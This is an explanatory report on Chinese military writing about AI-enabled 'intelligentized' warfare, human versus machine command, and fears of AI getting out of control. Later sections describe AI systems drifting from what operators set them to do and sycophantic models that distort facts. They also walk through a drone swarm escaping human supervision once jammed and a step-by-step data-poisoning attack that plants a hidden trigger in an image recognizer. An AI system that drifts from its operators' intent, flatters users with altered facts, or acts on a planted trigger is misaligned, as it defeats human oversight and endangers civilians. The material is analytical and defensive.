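# Chinese military writings on AI warfare and the risk of losing control of AI

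## What is intelligentized warfare, and who in China writes about it?

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争, *zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is the term China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use for war in which artificial intelligence is used throughout sensing, command, weapons and influence operations. The PLA is the army of the Chinese Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. Since about 2016, PLA officers, teachers and engineers have written extensively about how AI will change fighting. Most of this writing is about how to win, but some of it warns that AI could get out of control. Those warnings matter outside China because some forecasts of an AI race with the United States assume that China's military would deploy dangerous systems without worrying about losing control of them.

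A second phrase, military intelligentization (军事智能化), often appears alongside intelligentized warfare. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) wrote in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, that intelligentized warfare tends to mean AI in combat, while military intelligentization covers every military use of AI. They added that Chinese writers do not distinguish the terms very strictly.

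### Three stages

PLA theorists describe intelligentization as the last stage in a sequence. In 2020 Xi summed up the modernization of the force as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", with the goal of a world-class military by mid-century. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain the three terms in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons in the numbers and quality of other major militaries. Informatization means drawing digital data from those weapons and connecting them. By then the weapons produce more data than human staffs can handle, and intelligentization means using AI to manage the data, speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons.

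In artillery, for example, a mechanizing brigade replaces its towed guns with self-propelled howitzers that can keep up with tanks. An informatized brigade connects the howitzers to a drone, whose operator sends a target's coordinates straight to a screen in the howitzer. In an intelligentized brigade, software compares the pictures from dozens of drones, ranks the targets and proposes which howitzer should fire at each one.

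In *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑*, Wang Huaimin (2024), a computer scientist at the National University of Defense Technology, describes the three stages as a staircase in which the mechanized age produced the computer, which took armies past the limits of mechanization, and the information age produced AI, which will take them past the limits of informatization. In practice the PLA works on all three at once. In March 2026 a military spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, for the first time listed intelligentization alongside mechanization and informatization among the purposes of the defence budget. Guo (2026), in *国防支出首提“智能化”*, a report for the newspaper Global Times, quoted the military commentator Zhang Junshe as saying that mechanization was basically complete and informatization had made important progress, but intelligentization had "just started". Most of the literature therefore describes a force that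 its writers hope to have, not the present PLA.

### From newspaper topic to party policy

Ten years before that budget, Chinese strategists were still writing mainly about networks. Iida traces the change through official texts in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a standard textbook from the Academy of Military Sciences, predicted that future wars would be informatized, meaning that each side would use superior information to run joint operations and paralyse the enemy's command, partly by cyberattack. The government's 2015 white paper on military strategy told the PLA to prepare for "informatized local wars", and neither text treated AI as a separate stage of warfare.

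PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, published early articles on intelligentized warfare in 2016, the year DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. On 18 October 2017 Xi told the party's 19th congress that the PLA should "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". A party congress meets every five years, and officials take their vocabulary from the leader's report to it. Officers who wrote about AI after the speech were writing about a task Xi had assigned to the PLA.

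The 2019 defence white paper cautiously described war as moving towards informatized warfare, with intelligentized warfare "on the horizon". *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) notes that the National Defense University went further in its 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, making intelligentized warfare central to the textbook. At the 20th party congress in October 2022, Xi told the PLA to study the laws of informatized and intelligentized war together, and to build unmanned, intelligent combat forces faster.

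### No official definition

Despite that endorsement, the PLA has published no official definition of intelligentized warfare and no doctrine for fighting it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan read 52 articles published by party, government and military outlets in the three years after Xi's 2017 speech. Most of the writers did not define the term. The writers disagreed so much about the nature and consequences of this kind of warfare that Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA "has yet to reach an official understanding" of the basics.

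The writers whose work Iida collected disagree mainly about whether AI breaks with the informatized force or completes it. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University compared AI to gunpowder and the steam engine, each of which made older armies obsolete. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the Army Infantry College, called intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, took a middle position, arguing that the new warfare grows out of the old because AI is a kind of information technology, but that it might still prove as revolutionary as nuclear weapons, depending on how far AI develops.

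This disagreement can affect how the military organizes command. An officer who thinks AI completes informatization can treat it as a better tool for the existing staff and chain of command. An officer who expects a break from informatization has reason to redesign the command system around machines, which makes the question of who controls them much harder.

It is unclear whether a newer official text has settled the matter. In November 2026 the PLA was distributing a new edition of its glossary of military terms, the first since 2011, with more than 80 per cent of the content changed. The PLA Daily report *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* (Kang and Jia, 2026) lists "unmanned swarm saturation attack" and "bionic robot technology" among the new entries. It mentions no entry for intelligentized warfare, and an expert who worked on the glossary told Kang and Jia that it meets the needs of joint operations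 under future "informatized conditions". The report names only a few terms, so the glossary may still define intelligentized warfare.

The PLA has doctrine, in the sense of binding rules for operations, but does not publish it. The Central Military Commission put a trial outline for joint operations into force in November 2020 without releasing the text. Foreign analysts therefore have to infer the doctrine from articles, textbooks and speeches.

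### Who writes, and where

The Central Military Commission sets the direction, and several kinds of institution work out the details. The Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute, answers directly to the Commission and helps write doctrine. Its specialists worked on the new glossary. The National Defense University trains senior officers. The National University of Defense Technology trains engineers and scientists and does much of the PLA's own computing research. The academies of the individual services rank below these, and include the infantry college and the naval engineering university where some of the writers in Iida's survey teach. Engineers in the state-owned defence industry also write about the subject. One in Iida's survey worked for China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military electronics.

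Serving officers also write about intelligentized warfare. Wang and colleagues found that between January 2024 and July 2025, PLA Daily ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The writers included members of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, and staff of the three big institutions. The news agency Xinhua and other state media with civilian readers reprinted many of the articles.

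These texts vary widely in authority. No official ranking exists, so they are listed below by how close each outlet is to the people who give orders.

| Rank | Outlet | Who stands behind it | What a passage there is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speeches and congress reports | Xi and the party leadership | An instruction to the whole PLA, usually a phrase with no detail |
| 2 | Defence white papers | The State Council, China's cabinet | An agreed government position, with foreign readers in mind |
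| 3 | Textbooks such as *Science of Military Strategy* | Academy of Military Sciences; National Defense University | What senior officers study |
| 4 | *China Military Science* | Academy of Military Sciences | Considered argument by established theorists, sometimes ahead of policy |
| 5 | Theory pages of PLA Daily | The Central Military Commission's newspaper | A topic that the editors approve of, with opinions that belong to the author |
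| 6 | Technical journals | Universities and defence-industry institutes | What engineers are working on, or would like to |

More authoritative sources give less detail. Xi's speeches bind everyone but contain almost nothing about how a machine should share a decision with a commander. That discussion appears in PLA Daily and journal articles, which are not binding. Pollpeter and Kerrigan took three quarters of their articles from PLA Daily and one other military newspaper, *China Defense News*, and warned that the ideas in their sample may not represent official policy.

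An author's rank can mislead as well. Major General Zeng Haiqing, whom Wang and colleagues quote on "intelligent combat systems" that allow "instant kills", belonged to the Henan Provincial Military District. Such districts mainly handle conscription, reserves and mobilization. What a general in such a post writes shows that the idea is respectable, but it is weak evidence of what the people who design command systems intend.

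The PLA's leaders are unhappy with the quality of this work. *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang 2026) describes the Regulations on Military Theory Work, in force since 1 March 2026. The PLA has not released the full text, so Tang pieced the contents together from a press release, a spokesman's explanation and a series in PLA Daily. Party committees now hold overall responsibility for theory, research units run the projects, and panels that include the likely users judge the results. The rules require researchers to study how informatized and intelligentized wars are won. They are also meant to correct what PLA Daily called "self-directed agendas, shortsightedness, and exaggeration". Many articles from the preceding decade came out of the system the PLA is now trying to repair, so they should be read with that complaint in mind. If the rules work, later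 articles should reflect the PLA's research priorities more than individual authors' enthusiasms.

### The decision cycle and the human's place in it

Much of the argument for AI in this literature rests on an idea from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. He described combat as a repeated cycle, often called the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. Observing means gathering information, and orienting means interpreting it. The side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished reacting to the last change.

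PLA authors compare wars by the length of this cycle. A writer in PLA Daily (2021) estimated that it took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously. The trend is real, but the series seems to mix different activities. The American-led coalition needed roughly three days in 1991 to plan one day's air strikes, whereas the figure for 2020 describes a single aircraft hitting what it has just seen, and planning a campaign still takes far longer than seconds. The writer nevertheless concluded that any commander who decides from experience alone is already too slow.

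Specialists describe the human role in such a cycle as in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve each action. On a warship under missile attack, for example, an officer would authorise every interception. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene, so the ship's system would fire and the officer could stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running. The crew would switch it on, and it would shoot at whatever fits its settings.

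These categories don't always show how much control a person has. An officer with two seconds to veto a launch is on the loop in name only, and one who always approves the software's top-ranked option is in the loop but adds very little. A faster decision cycle makes both problems more likely, so writers who call for both speed and human control should explain how the two fit together.

### The subject in late 2026

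By the autumn of 2026, PLA Daily was treating the arrival of intelligentized warfare as settled and its own readers' preparation as the problem. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an essay on the timing and momentum of military intelligentization that the newspaper published on 24 October, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies put a technical advance to use, it changes their way of fighting almost by force, and often against the commander's will. The quotation gives a party army Marxist authority for the view that nobody can opt out. Engels was writing about commanders' inability to control the course of military change, not about weapons that disobey.

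A month later, Zhang Xicheng (2026) made the same point in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, comparing preparation for intelligentized war to a compulsory question that also rewards whoever answers first. Zhang complained that some units receive new equipment but keep the planning habits of mechanized war, and that smart weapons without shared data or trained people remain "technological ornaments". In a related argument on 1 October, PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* (2026), roughly "military rules come before algorithms", had said that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war by technology alone, and that a technical advantage does not automatically become fighting power.

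The newspaper's articles that autumn described similar divisions of labour between people and machines. Zhang and Meng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, assigned AI to assemble the battlefield picture and left strategic judgement to people. Yang (2026), in *把握好智能化联合作战筹划中的辩证关系*, an essay on planning joint operations, summed up the arrangement in a slogan: people set the direction, machines run the projections, and people make the decision.

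## How much do Chinese military writers want machines to decide?

At headquarters, most Chinese military writers want machines to advise and people to decide. They are more willing to let weapons at the front act alone. It is hard to confine this autonomy to the front, because the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive also makes a commander who deliberates look slow.

### Who decides at headquarters

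A PLA Daily article of 31 December 2024 argued for the usual position on command, in which "humans plan and AI executes". Under this model, commanders devise the strategy and tactics, and AI carries them out with some human oversight. The writer's reasons were responsibility, creativity and the opacity of algorithms. *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (The Star, 2025) gives an English account of the article.

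The writer argued that a commander can reflect on a decision, answer for it and refine the plan, while AI can neither examine its own actions nor take the blame for them. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, cites a 2025 article in the same newspaper that similarly argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Better software does not weaken this argument, because when a program recommends a strike, a military court can try only the colonel who approved it.

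The writer's argument about creativity is weaker because it rests on AI's present abilities, which could improve. The writer holds that people respond to a changing situation and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, whereas AI stays within limits fixed by its algorithms and seldom produces anything original. Other PLA authors already cite Go, where programs found strong moves that no professional would have played, as evidence that machines will out-think commanders.

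Nobody can tell from a neural network why it recommended one option over another. Because of this opacity, the writer concluded that a person should make the final decision and catch the errors. But opacity also weakens this check, because a commander who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation has trouble knowing when to overrule it. In June 2026, PLA Daily warned of models that alter facts to match a user's biases, according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026).

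Taken literally, "humans plan and AI executes" leaves the shooting to machines, so it protects the commander's authority over the plan much better than anyone's authority over a particular shot. The writer also described a more cautious arrangement, in which machines analyse data and suggest actions and commanders make the final decisions, and added that even autonomous missile defences typically rely on a human operator for the last step. That example is weak, because some of the guns that defend warships against missiles have had a fully automatic mode since about 1980 for attacks that leave the crew only seconds to respond.

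### The path to machine command

Other contributors to the same newspaper expect the commander's share to shrink. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, found 40 that discussed AI in military decision-making, and some of them described a path with three phases:

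1. AI improves a person's decision. A commander preparing an attack across a river, for example, could ask a language model about similar attacks in past wars.
2. AI does the planning. The commander gives general guidance, such as the objective and the time available, and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan or the whole operational plan.
3. AI works through the entire process, from planning to combat, and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

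The second phase is the first to conflict with "humans plan and AI executes", because the machine now does the planning. The commander still approves the plan, but a plan for a large operation contains thousands of linked choices about routes, timings, ammunition and targets, and a person with an hour to review it will change very few of them.

The writers who thought AI would probably reach the third phase noted that it had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar examination and 99 per cent in a biology olympiad, so they expected it to surpass most commanders as well. They also argued that only AI might one day be able to defeat such an AI. AlphaGo had learned from games between human players, but its successor AlphaZero became stronger by learning only from games against itself. Similarly, a military AI could learn to fight future wars without studying how people fought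 past ones.

If the claim is right, it is the most serious challenge in this literature to human command. An officer who insisted on reviewing each decision would slow the machine down and, on average, make its choices worse, and the side that removed the officer would win. But the analogy with Go doesn't establish this. Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a program can easily play millions of real games. An AI that practises war must use a simulation, and it learns whatever the designers assumed about weapons, morale and the enemy. Other authors in Takagi's sample raised the related problem that reconnaissance produces masses of unlabelled data, some of which the enemy has faked. One view was that only quantum computers could let a system learn within minutes or seconds during a battle.

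Some of the disagreement arises because the writers are discussing different periods. Several who expected a great deal from future AI accepted that current systems can only help to draft, simulate and improve plans. Others thought AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it until the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than their makers, and that people would rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future. A commitment to human command that lasts only until AI overtakes people is weaker than one based on responsibility, which would still apply after that point.

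By August 2026 a more prestigious outlet, *China Military Science*, had published an argument for automation. Bloomberg's report that month, which the Ukrainian site Internetua republished, described two articles in the journal's latest issue. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that the PLA should gather huge amounts of combat data and display the situation in real time, then use algorithms to produce the optimal plans and AI to automate decision-making in real time. The other article, by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, proposed strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop their plans.

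The two proposals could lead to very different headquarters. The scholars would keep the commander as the planner, with better help, while Zhu would have the algorithm supply the plan and make some decisions without waiting for a person. Bloomberg's summary doesn't specify which decisions the general would automate, so it is unclear how far Zhu would go. Letting an algorithm choose which battery fires at an incoming missile is ordinary air defence, but letting it commit a brigade would be the third phase of the path described in 2023. The article carries some weight because Zhu trains the army's communications and command specialists, but it is not an order.

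Engineers have kept to a similar division in some of their experiments. Jia and colleagues, a group of PLA researchers, built an artificial commander for simulations of whole campaigns. These simulations normally need senior officers to respond to unforeseen events, but such officers are scarce and busy. Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab* describes a machine that replaces them only in the laboratory, where it tests plans for conflicts over Taiwan or in the South China Sea. Outside the laboratory, people keep command at headquarters, while drones and robot dogs at the front get more freedom to move and the power to fire.

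### Why command is a sore point for the PLA

The PLA last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, and few of its serving officers have commanded troops in combat. Since the mid-2010s its own press has complained of the "five incapables" (五个不会), meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make an operational decision, deploy their forces or deal with the unexpected. The phrase is meant to push units into harder training, and it does not measure how many commanders fall short.

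Much of what PLA authors want from AI would address these complaints. In the articles Takagi read, AI would assemble a picture of the battlefield, predict how well a commander's chosen action would work and suggest when to move units. But some of the same articles warned that a language model gives only random answers about military matters absent from its training data. An inexperienced officer would therefore get more help from AI in a battle that goes roughly to plan than in one that takes an unexpected turn.

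In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) describes a less direct remedy, in which AI simulations could train forces that lack combat experience and generate data for an eventual "command brain", a system that would help run a battle. Nouwens finds that PLA researchers see such a system as the next step, but a distant one because of unreliable software, shortages of trustworthy data and of talent, and political risk.

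The political risk comes from the PLA's duty to the party. Units have both a military commander and a political commissar, an officer who protects the party's authority and oversees indoctrination and appointments. In *Peace Disease*, a study for the American think tank CSIS, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) argue that this arrangement could cause disagreement and confusion in combat, and limit initiative when a unit must respond quickly. Party leaders, however, consider it a strength.

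Militaries often meet the need for speed with mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and lets subordinates choose how to reach it. If a company loses contact with headquarters, for example, its captain can change the route without asking. Some PLA researchers want more of this. But it requires leaders to trust their subordinates' judgement and loyalty, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…* that it conflicts with Beijing's preference for centralized political control.

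AI seems to offer speed without having to trust junior officers to decide for themselves. If software lets a central headquarters absorb reports from hundreds of units and issue new orders within minutes, a captain needs less freedom. Noon and Bassler, in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found that Chinese theorists describe AI as a way to improve centralized decision-making immeasurably. They also saw that a force organized around one decision-making centre gives the enemy an obvious target.

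Another approach is to put the commander's decisions into the plan before the fighting starts. In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, Dahm (2020), a former US Navy intelligence officer, argues that PLA theorists treat war as a scientific process with calculable outcomes, and believe that designers can build command into systems and operational plans. A unit or drone that lost contact would then follow choices its commander had made earlier. Dahm therefore disputes the common view that the PLA would stop working once cut off from the centre. The approach works as long as the planners foresaw the situation.

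### Do the purges make machines more attractive?

Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, thinks the leadership has a newer reason to want machines. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who led its Joint Staff Department. They were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six generals Xi had appointed to the Commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remained, whose career had been in discipline inspection. When Lim wrote in August, the post of chief of the Joint Staff, the officer responsible for operational planning, was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

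Lim argues that Xi's distrust of the army's commanders explains both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI. In Lim's account, Xi is removing commanders and investing in machines that he hopes will make up for the loss. Yet PLA Daily, the army's own newspaper, asserts more and more often that machines cannot replace the human commander.

*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), which draws on thousands of PLA procurement requests, concludes that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. A few months before the January investigations, Nouwens had suggested that if corruption among senior officers persisted, leaders could turn to AI in command to guard against disloyalty.

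The PLA does have a shortage of experienced commanders. Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, noted that the Pentagon's latest report on China's military lists 43 generals and admirals purged since July 2023, and that 29 of them were senior operational commanders. Saunders explains in *PLA Watch #17* that Xi's earlier purge, in 2013–15, largely left such commanders in place. In November 2026, Jones and colleagues still found it unclear whether the replacements were effective in combat or mainly loyal.

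The evidence that Xi wants machines to fill the gap is much weaker. Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for substituting machines for people, and quotes no speech or order in which a Chinese leader proposes it. PLA Daily is the Commission's newspaper and its articles need authorization, so the lack of support may only show what officers are allowed to publish. Still, without direct evidence, the argument rests on two policies that occur at the same time and would complement each other.

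The dates do not fit Lim's theory especially well. Xi made military intelligentization a party task in 2017, and PLA Daily's writers described the path to machine command in 2023, when the current purge was just beginning. The purge cannot explain why the PLA began this effort, though it could be a reason to speed it up. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reported that Xi told the Politburo on 30 July 2026 that the PLA should make more use of unmanned intelligent technologies and gradually build an "intelligent military system". Lim's theory would predict this, but Xi had been calling for it since long before the generals fell.

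Armed forces that have not purged their commanders want the same software. The United States used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran in 2026, and American officers cite the same large volume of data and need for speed. These pressures would push the PLA towards decision support even if Xi trusted all its generals.

An article in China Leadership Monitor offers a rival account of the purges. It examined the biographies of the officers involved and found more support for the view that most of the purges aim to clean up corruption-prone parts of the PLA and ready it for combat by 2027. On this reading, Xi wants better commanders, and the empty posts are a side effect of getting them. Wuthnow, in *The Danger in the Middle*, expects new commanders to be firmly in place by the late 2020s or early 2030s. If so, the shortage could end before a machine exists that could fill it.

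A machine would probably not solve a problem of loyalty either, because people have to choose its training data, maintain it and decide which of its recommendations reach the leader. A leader who distrusts generals could come to distrust those people as well.

Lim's argument about data is stronger, and does not depend on what Xi intends. Suppose that a brigade has 60 working vehicles out of 100, but its commander, having watched superiors disappear, reports 90. Decision-support software that draws on readiness reports will plan an attack for 90, and its plan will look more precise than a nervous staff officer's. The PLA has reason to worry about such reports. Disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", and Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and maintenance records among the likely effects of corruption. Lim excludes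 systems that learn mainly from sensors, such as those that track submarines or recognize targets in pictures, because they do not depend on honest readiness reports. The distortion would be worst in the software that might stand in for weak commanders.

### Weapons and the retreat from the front

PLA authors are much more willing to let machines replace soldiers than to let them replace commanders. Noon and Bassler found that strategists expect autonomous systems to gradually replace people in front-line combat, starting with aircraft. The writers Takagi cites say robots need no sleep, feel no fear, and can work at depths and heights where crewed machines cannot. They add that small unmanned weapons are easier to hide, which suits surprise attacks, and could watch China's long borders with fewer troops.

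The two main ways of using such weapons differ in where they put people. In a human-machine team, a crew stays close to the fight and directs the machines around it. In one version, a piloted fighter serves as a "mothership" for several drones, which fly ahead to scout, jam or attack while the crew stays further from the enemy. Some of Takagi's authors preferred such teams in intense fighting because people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses.

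A swarm consists of many cheap drones that coordinate among themselves and need no person nearby. Each drone follows simple rules about spacing, sharing what it has seen and dividing up targets. If the enemy shoots down ten, the others close the gaps without waiting for instructions. The Chinese writers Takagi cites hoped that drones with different functions would together form a "collective intelligence" that no single machine has. This coordination also makes a swarm hard to supervise, because its behaviour comes from thousands of small interactions that nobody chose individually.

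Dahm describes a January 2020 Chinese article that names several kinds of autonomous operation. In "autonomous swarm attrition warfare", large numbers of unmanned systems wear the enemy down with coordinated attacks from many directions. In "autonomous dormant assault warfare", weapons lie hidden near an important target until something activates them. An underwater drone might wait for weeks on the seabed outside a naval base. Because radio hardly penetrates seawater, the drone, once activated, may have to identify a passing ship with no operator watching. Writers in PLA Daily imagined in 2023 that whole groups of autonomous weapons would control the deep sea and strike ships from below. Continuous human supervision would be difficult there even if no enemy tried to prevent it.

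### How a jammed swarm loses its human

A person can begin an air operation with full control and lose it within minutes. Suppose one officer is in charge of forty drones sent to find and destroy mobile missile launchers. The figures below are illustrative.

1. At first the officer is in the loop. Each drone that sees a possible launcher sends back a picture and waits for approval. The officer needs 15 seconds to study a picture and so can judge four a minute. If every drone reports one candidate a minute, forty pictures arrive in that time, and 36 of them go into a queue while the launchers drive away.
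2. The unit could bring in nine more officers. Instead it puts the one it has on the loop. Software now sorts the pictures, assigns drones to targets and starts each attack unless the officer stops it within ten seconds. The officer can halt an attack that looks obviously wrong but no longer examines most of the targets.
3. The enemy begins to jam, and the officer's link, now 45 kilometres long, fails. The links between the drones last longer. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so a neighbour 450 metres away comes through 10,000 times more strongly than an equally powerful transmitter 45 kilometres away. The swarm can still coordinate after it has lost the officer.
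4. The drones now do whatever their designers chose for this case. If they turn back, the enemy has beaten forty drones with a jammer. If they fly on to the last approved positions, they can hit a bridge, but a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour will have gone more than three kilometres in five minutes. If they keep searching and attack whatever matches their description of a launcher, they remain dangerous to the enemy, and the human is out of the loop.
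5. The only human control left is what people set before take-off, such as the search area, the permitted types of target and a time limit. If the two governments agree a ceasefire, or somebody notices that the area is full of fuel lorries shaped like launchers, no order to stop can reach the drones.

The attack in this example went ahead without human supervision, though no commander had planned it that way. The unit moved the officer from approving strikes to watching them because there were too many pictures to check, and the enemy then cut the link. Requiring a human to approve every strike would have prevented this, but the weapon would then stop working whenever the enemy jammed it. An army that expects heavy jamming therefore has a reason to choose the autonomous setting in advance.

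Relay aircraft can help keep the person connected by shortening the link, and some short-range drones trail a fibre-optic cable that radio jammers cannot affect. A crewed mothership nearby can also maintain the connection, but it puts people closer to the danger that unmanned weapons were supposed to spare them. The PLA's idea of building command into the plan amounts to the fifth step. The commander decides beforehand, in general terms, and the machine applies the decision to particular targets that the commander never sees.

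### Where the authors disagree

Nobody in this literature seems to argue for taking people out of war entirely. The writers Dahm surveyed said that people would still plan, organize and start wars, and warned against both the "anthropomorphization of weapons and the weaponization of humans". Chinese writers differ over what a commander must be able to do once fighting begins. Lim found that PLA Daily articles on autonomy usually describe commanders giving machines limited freedom while keeping the authority to intervene. Some of the writers Takagi studied imagined AI controlling unmanned weapons that fight autonomously, upgrade themselves at high speed and use tactics that defy human common sense. A commander could hardly intervene sensibly in such a battle, because mistakes and brilliant moves would look the same.

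Others in the same sample objected to going that far. One article warned against separating a weapon completely from human control, and another group wanted a human in the loop because a machine does not understand the laws of war. Experts with PLA ties have made similar objections in academic journals. Lawfare quotes some who thought delegating decisions to lethal autonomous weapons "may lead to escalation of conflicts".

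These differences rest on a practical question about whether communications will keep working in wartime. Writers who expect what Dahm translates as "ubiquitous networks", connecting every sensor, headquarters and weapon, can promise both swarms and a commander who is always able to step in. But *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that many Chinese defence experts doubted the PLA could protect its networks, keep communications working in a high-intensity war or develop trustworthy AI. If they are right about the networks, commanders will often have the authority to intervene but no means of doing so, and the PLA will have to choose between weapons that stop when they lose contact and weapons that carry on alone.

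## What do they mean when they warn that AI could get out of control?

Chinese military writers who warn about AI getting out of control usually mean that a weapon might misfire, that an enemy might corrupt a system, or that officers might trust a machine too much. They seldom mean an AI that deliberately works against its operators. The Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), makes these dangers easy to confuse because it joins the characters for "lose" and "control" without specifying who has lost control, or of what. Drivers use it for a skidding car, and PLA writers use it for anything from a drone to an international crisis.

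Sometimes the danger comes entirely from what a person types into an AI app that is working as intended. On 11 July 2026 PLA Daily ran a report by He and Chen (2026), *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口*, about a young soldier in the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that, like the PLA, answers to the Central Military Commission. He wanted an AI app to help him train, and was about to type in the standards for a five-kilometre cross-country run when his platoon leader stopped him. Outsiders could combine such details to work out how hard the unit trains. One of the unit's leaders told the reporters that soldiers should use AI without crossing lines or "losing control" (不失控).

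China's defence ministry has used the word *shikong* (loss of control) against the United States. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about American demands that technology companies let the military use their AI without restrictions, and about the use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that Jiang answered that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway", the official English for *shikong*. In the Chinese version, published by the Ministry of National Defense (2026) as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, Jiang objects to algorithms that hold the power of life and death. In this usage, loss of control results from a government recklessly handing too much to machines.

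The warnings about the machines themselves are easier to sort by cause. Suppose a PLA drone attacks one of the PLA's own supply trucks. A programming error may have made it fire, or the enemy may have tampered with its software. The drone may have been trained to recognize vehicles from pictures that looked nothing like this battlefield. Or it may have proposed the truck as a target to an officer, who approved the strike because the software is usually right. A PLA writer could call any of these *shikong*, but a programming error requires better engineering, tampering requires better security, unsuitable pictures require better data, and a careless approval requires better training for officers.

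### Runaway weapons

Several of the 2023 PLA Daily articles that Takagi surveyed discuss unmanned weapons that stop doing what their operators want. One traces the danger to flaws in design and manufacture. Others warn that AI could get out of control in a confusing battle and kill innocent people indiscriminately, because it has no morality, empathy or human-like consciousness.

A manufacturing flaw makes a weapon depart from its design, and inspectors may be able to find it, but a weapon that lacks understanding may follow its design exactly and still kill civilians. For example, if its designers programmed it to attack anyone carrying a long metal object inside a marked area, it would attack a farmer with a hoe. Testing the components would not reveal this problem, because every component works.

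A third explanation appeared on 19 August 2026, when PLA Daily published *把握军事智能体建设规律*, an essay by Kong, Chen and Sun (2026) on building military AI agents. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Kong and colleagues use the term broadly, for the combination of hardware, algorithms and rules of interaction that lets a military machine identify targets, judge a situation and plan its own actions. They list loss of control first among the risks, ahead of ethics and dependence on technology.

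They argue that the more autonomous an agent is, the less predictable it becomes and the more likely it is to drift from what people set it to do. If a highly autonomous agent then misjudges a complex battlefield, the damage may be irreversible and may set off a "catastrophic chain reaction". On this account, even careful manufacturing would not remove the unpredictability, because it comes with autonomy itself. An army chooses how much of this risk to accept when it decides how much autonomy to give the machine.

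Kong and colleagues do not explain how the chain reaction would spread, but an earlier passage of their essay suggests one way. In it, they praise agents for working in networks whose combined effect far exceeds the sum of the parts. Those networks could also spread errors. If one drone mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and shares the sighting, other drones may attack the bus without checking it with their own sensors.

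### Hijacked and poisoned systems

An enemy may corrupt a system even when the machine is sound and its operators are careful. Wang and colleagues, who read more than a hundred PLA-linked articles from January 2024 to July 2025, found writers worried about cyber vulnerabilities and "backdoors", ways into a system that its owner does not know about. Takagi's survey includes writers who feared in 2023 that an adversary would contaminate a language model's training data.

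Such an attack, known as data poisoning, can work long before a war. Suppose that the PLA trains an image recognizer partly on photographs from the internet:

1. An adversary posts thousands of pictures of trucks with a small white triangle on the door, all labelled as civilian vehicles.
2. The recognizer learns that a white triangle means "civilian".
3. The PLA tests the recognizer on its own pictures, none of which shows a triangle, and it passes.
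4. When the war starts, the adversary paints white triangles on its missile launchers, and the drones ignore them.

The adversary doesn't need to break into a Chinese network. The recognizer does what it was trained to do, but its training taught it something false. Because it isn't malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, the PLA's own tests would miss the problem.

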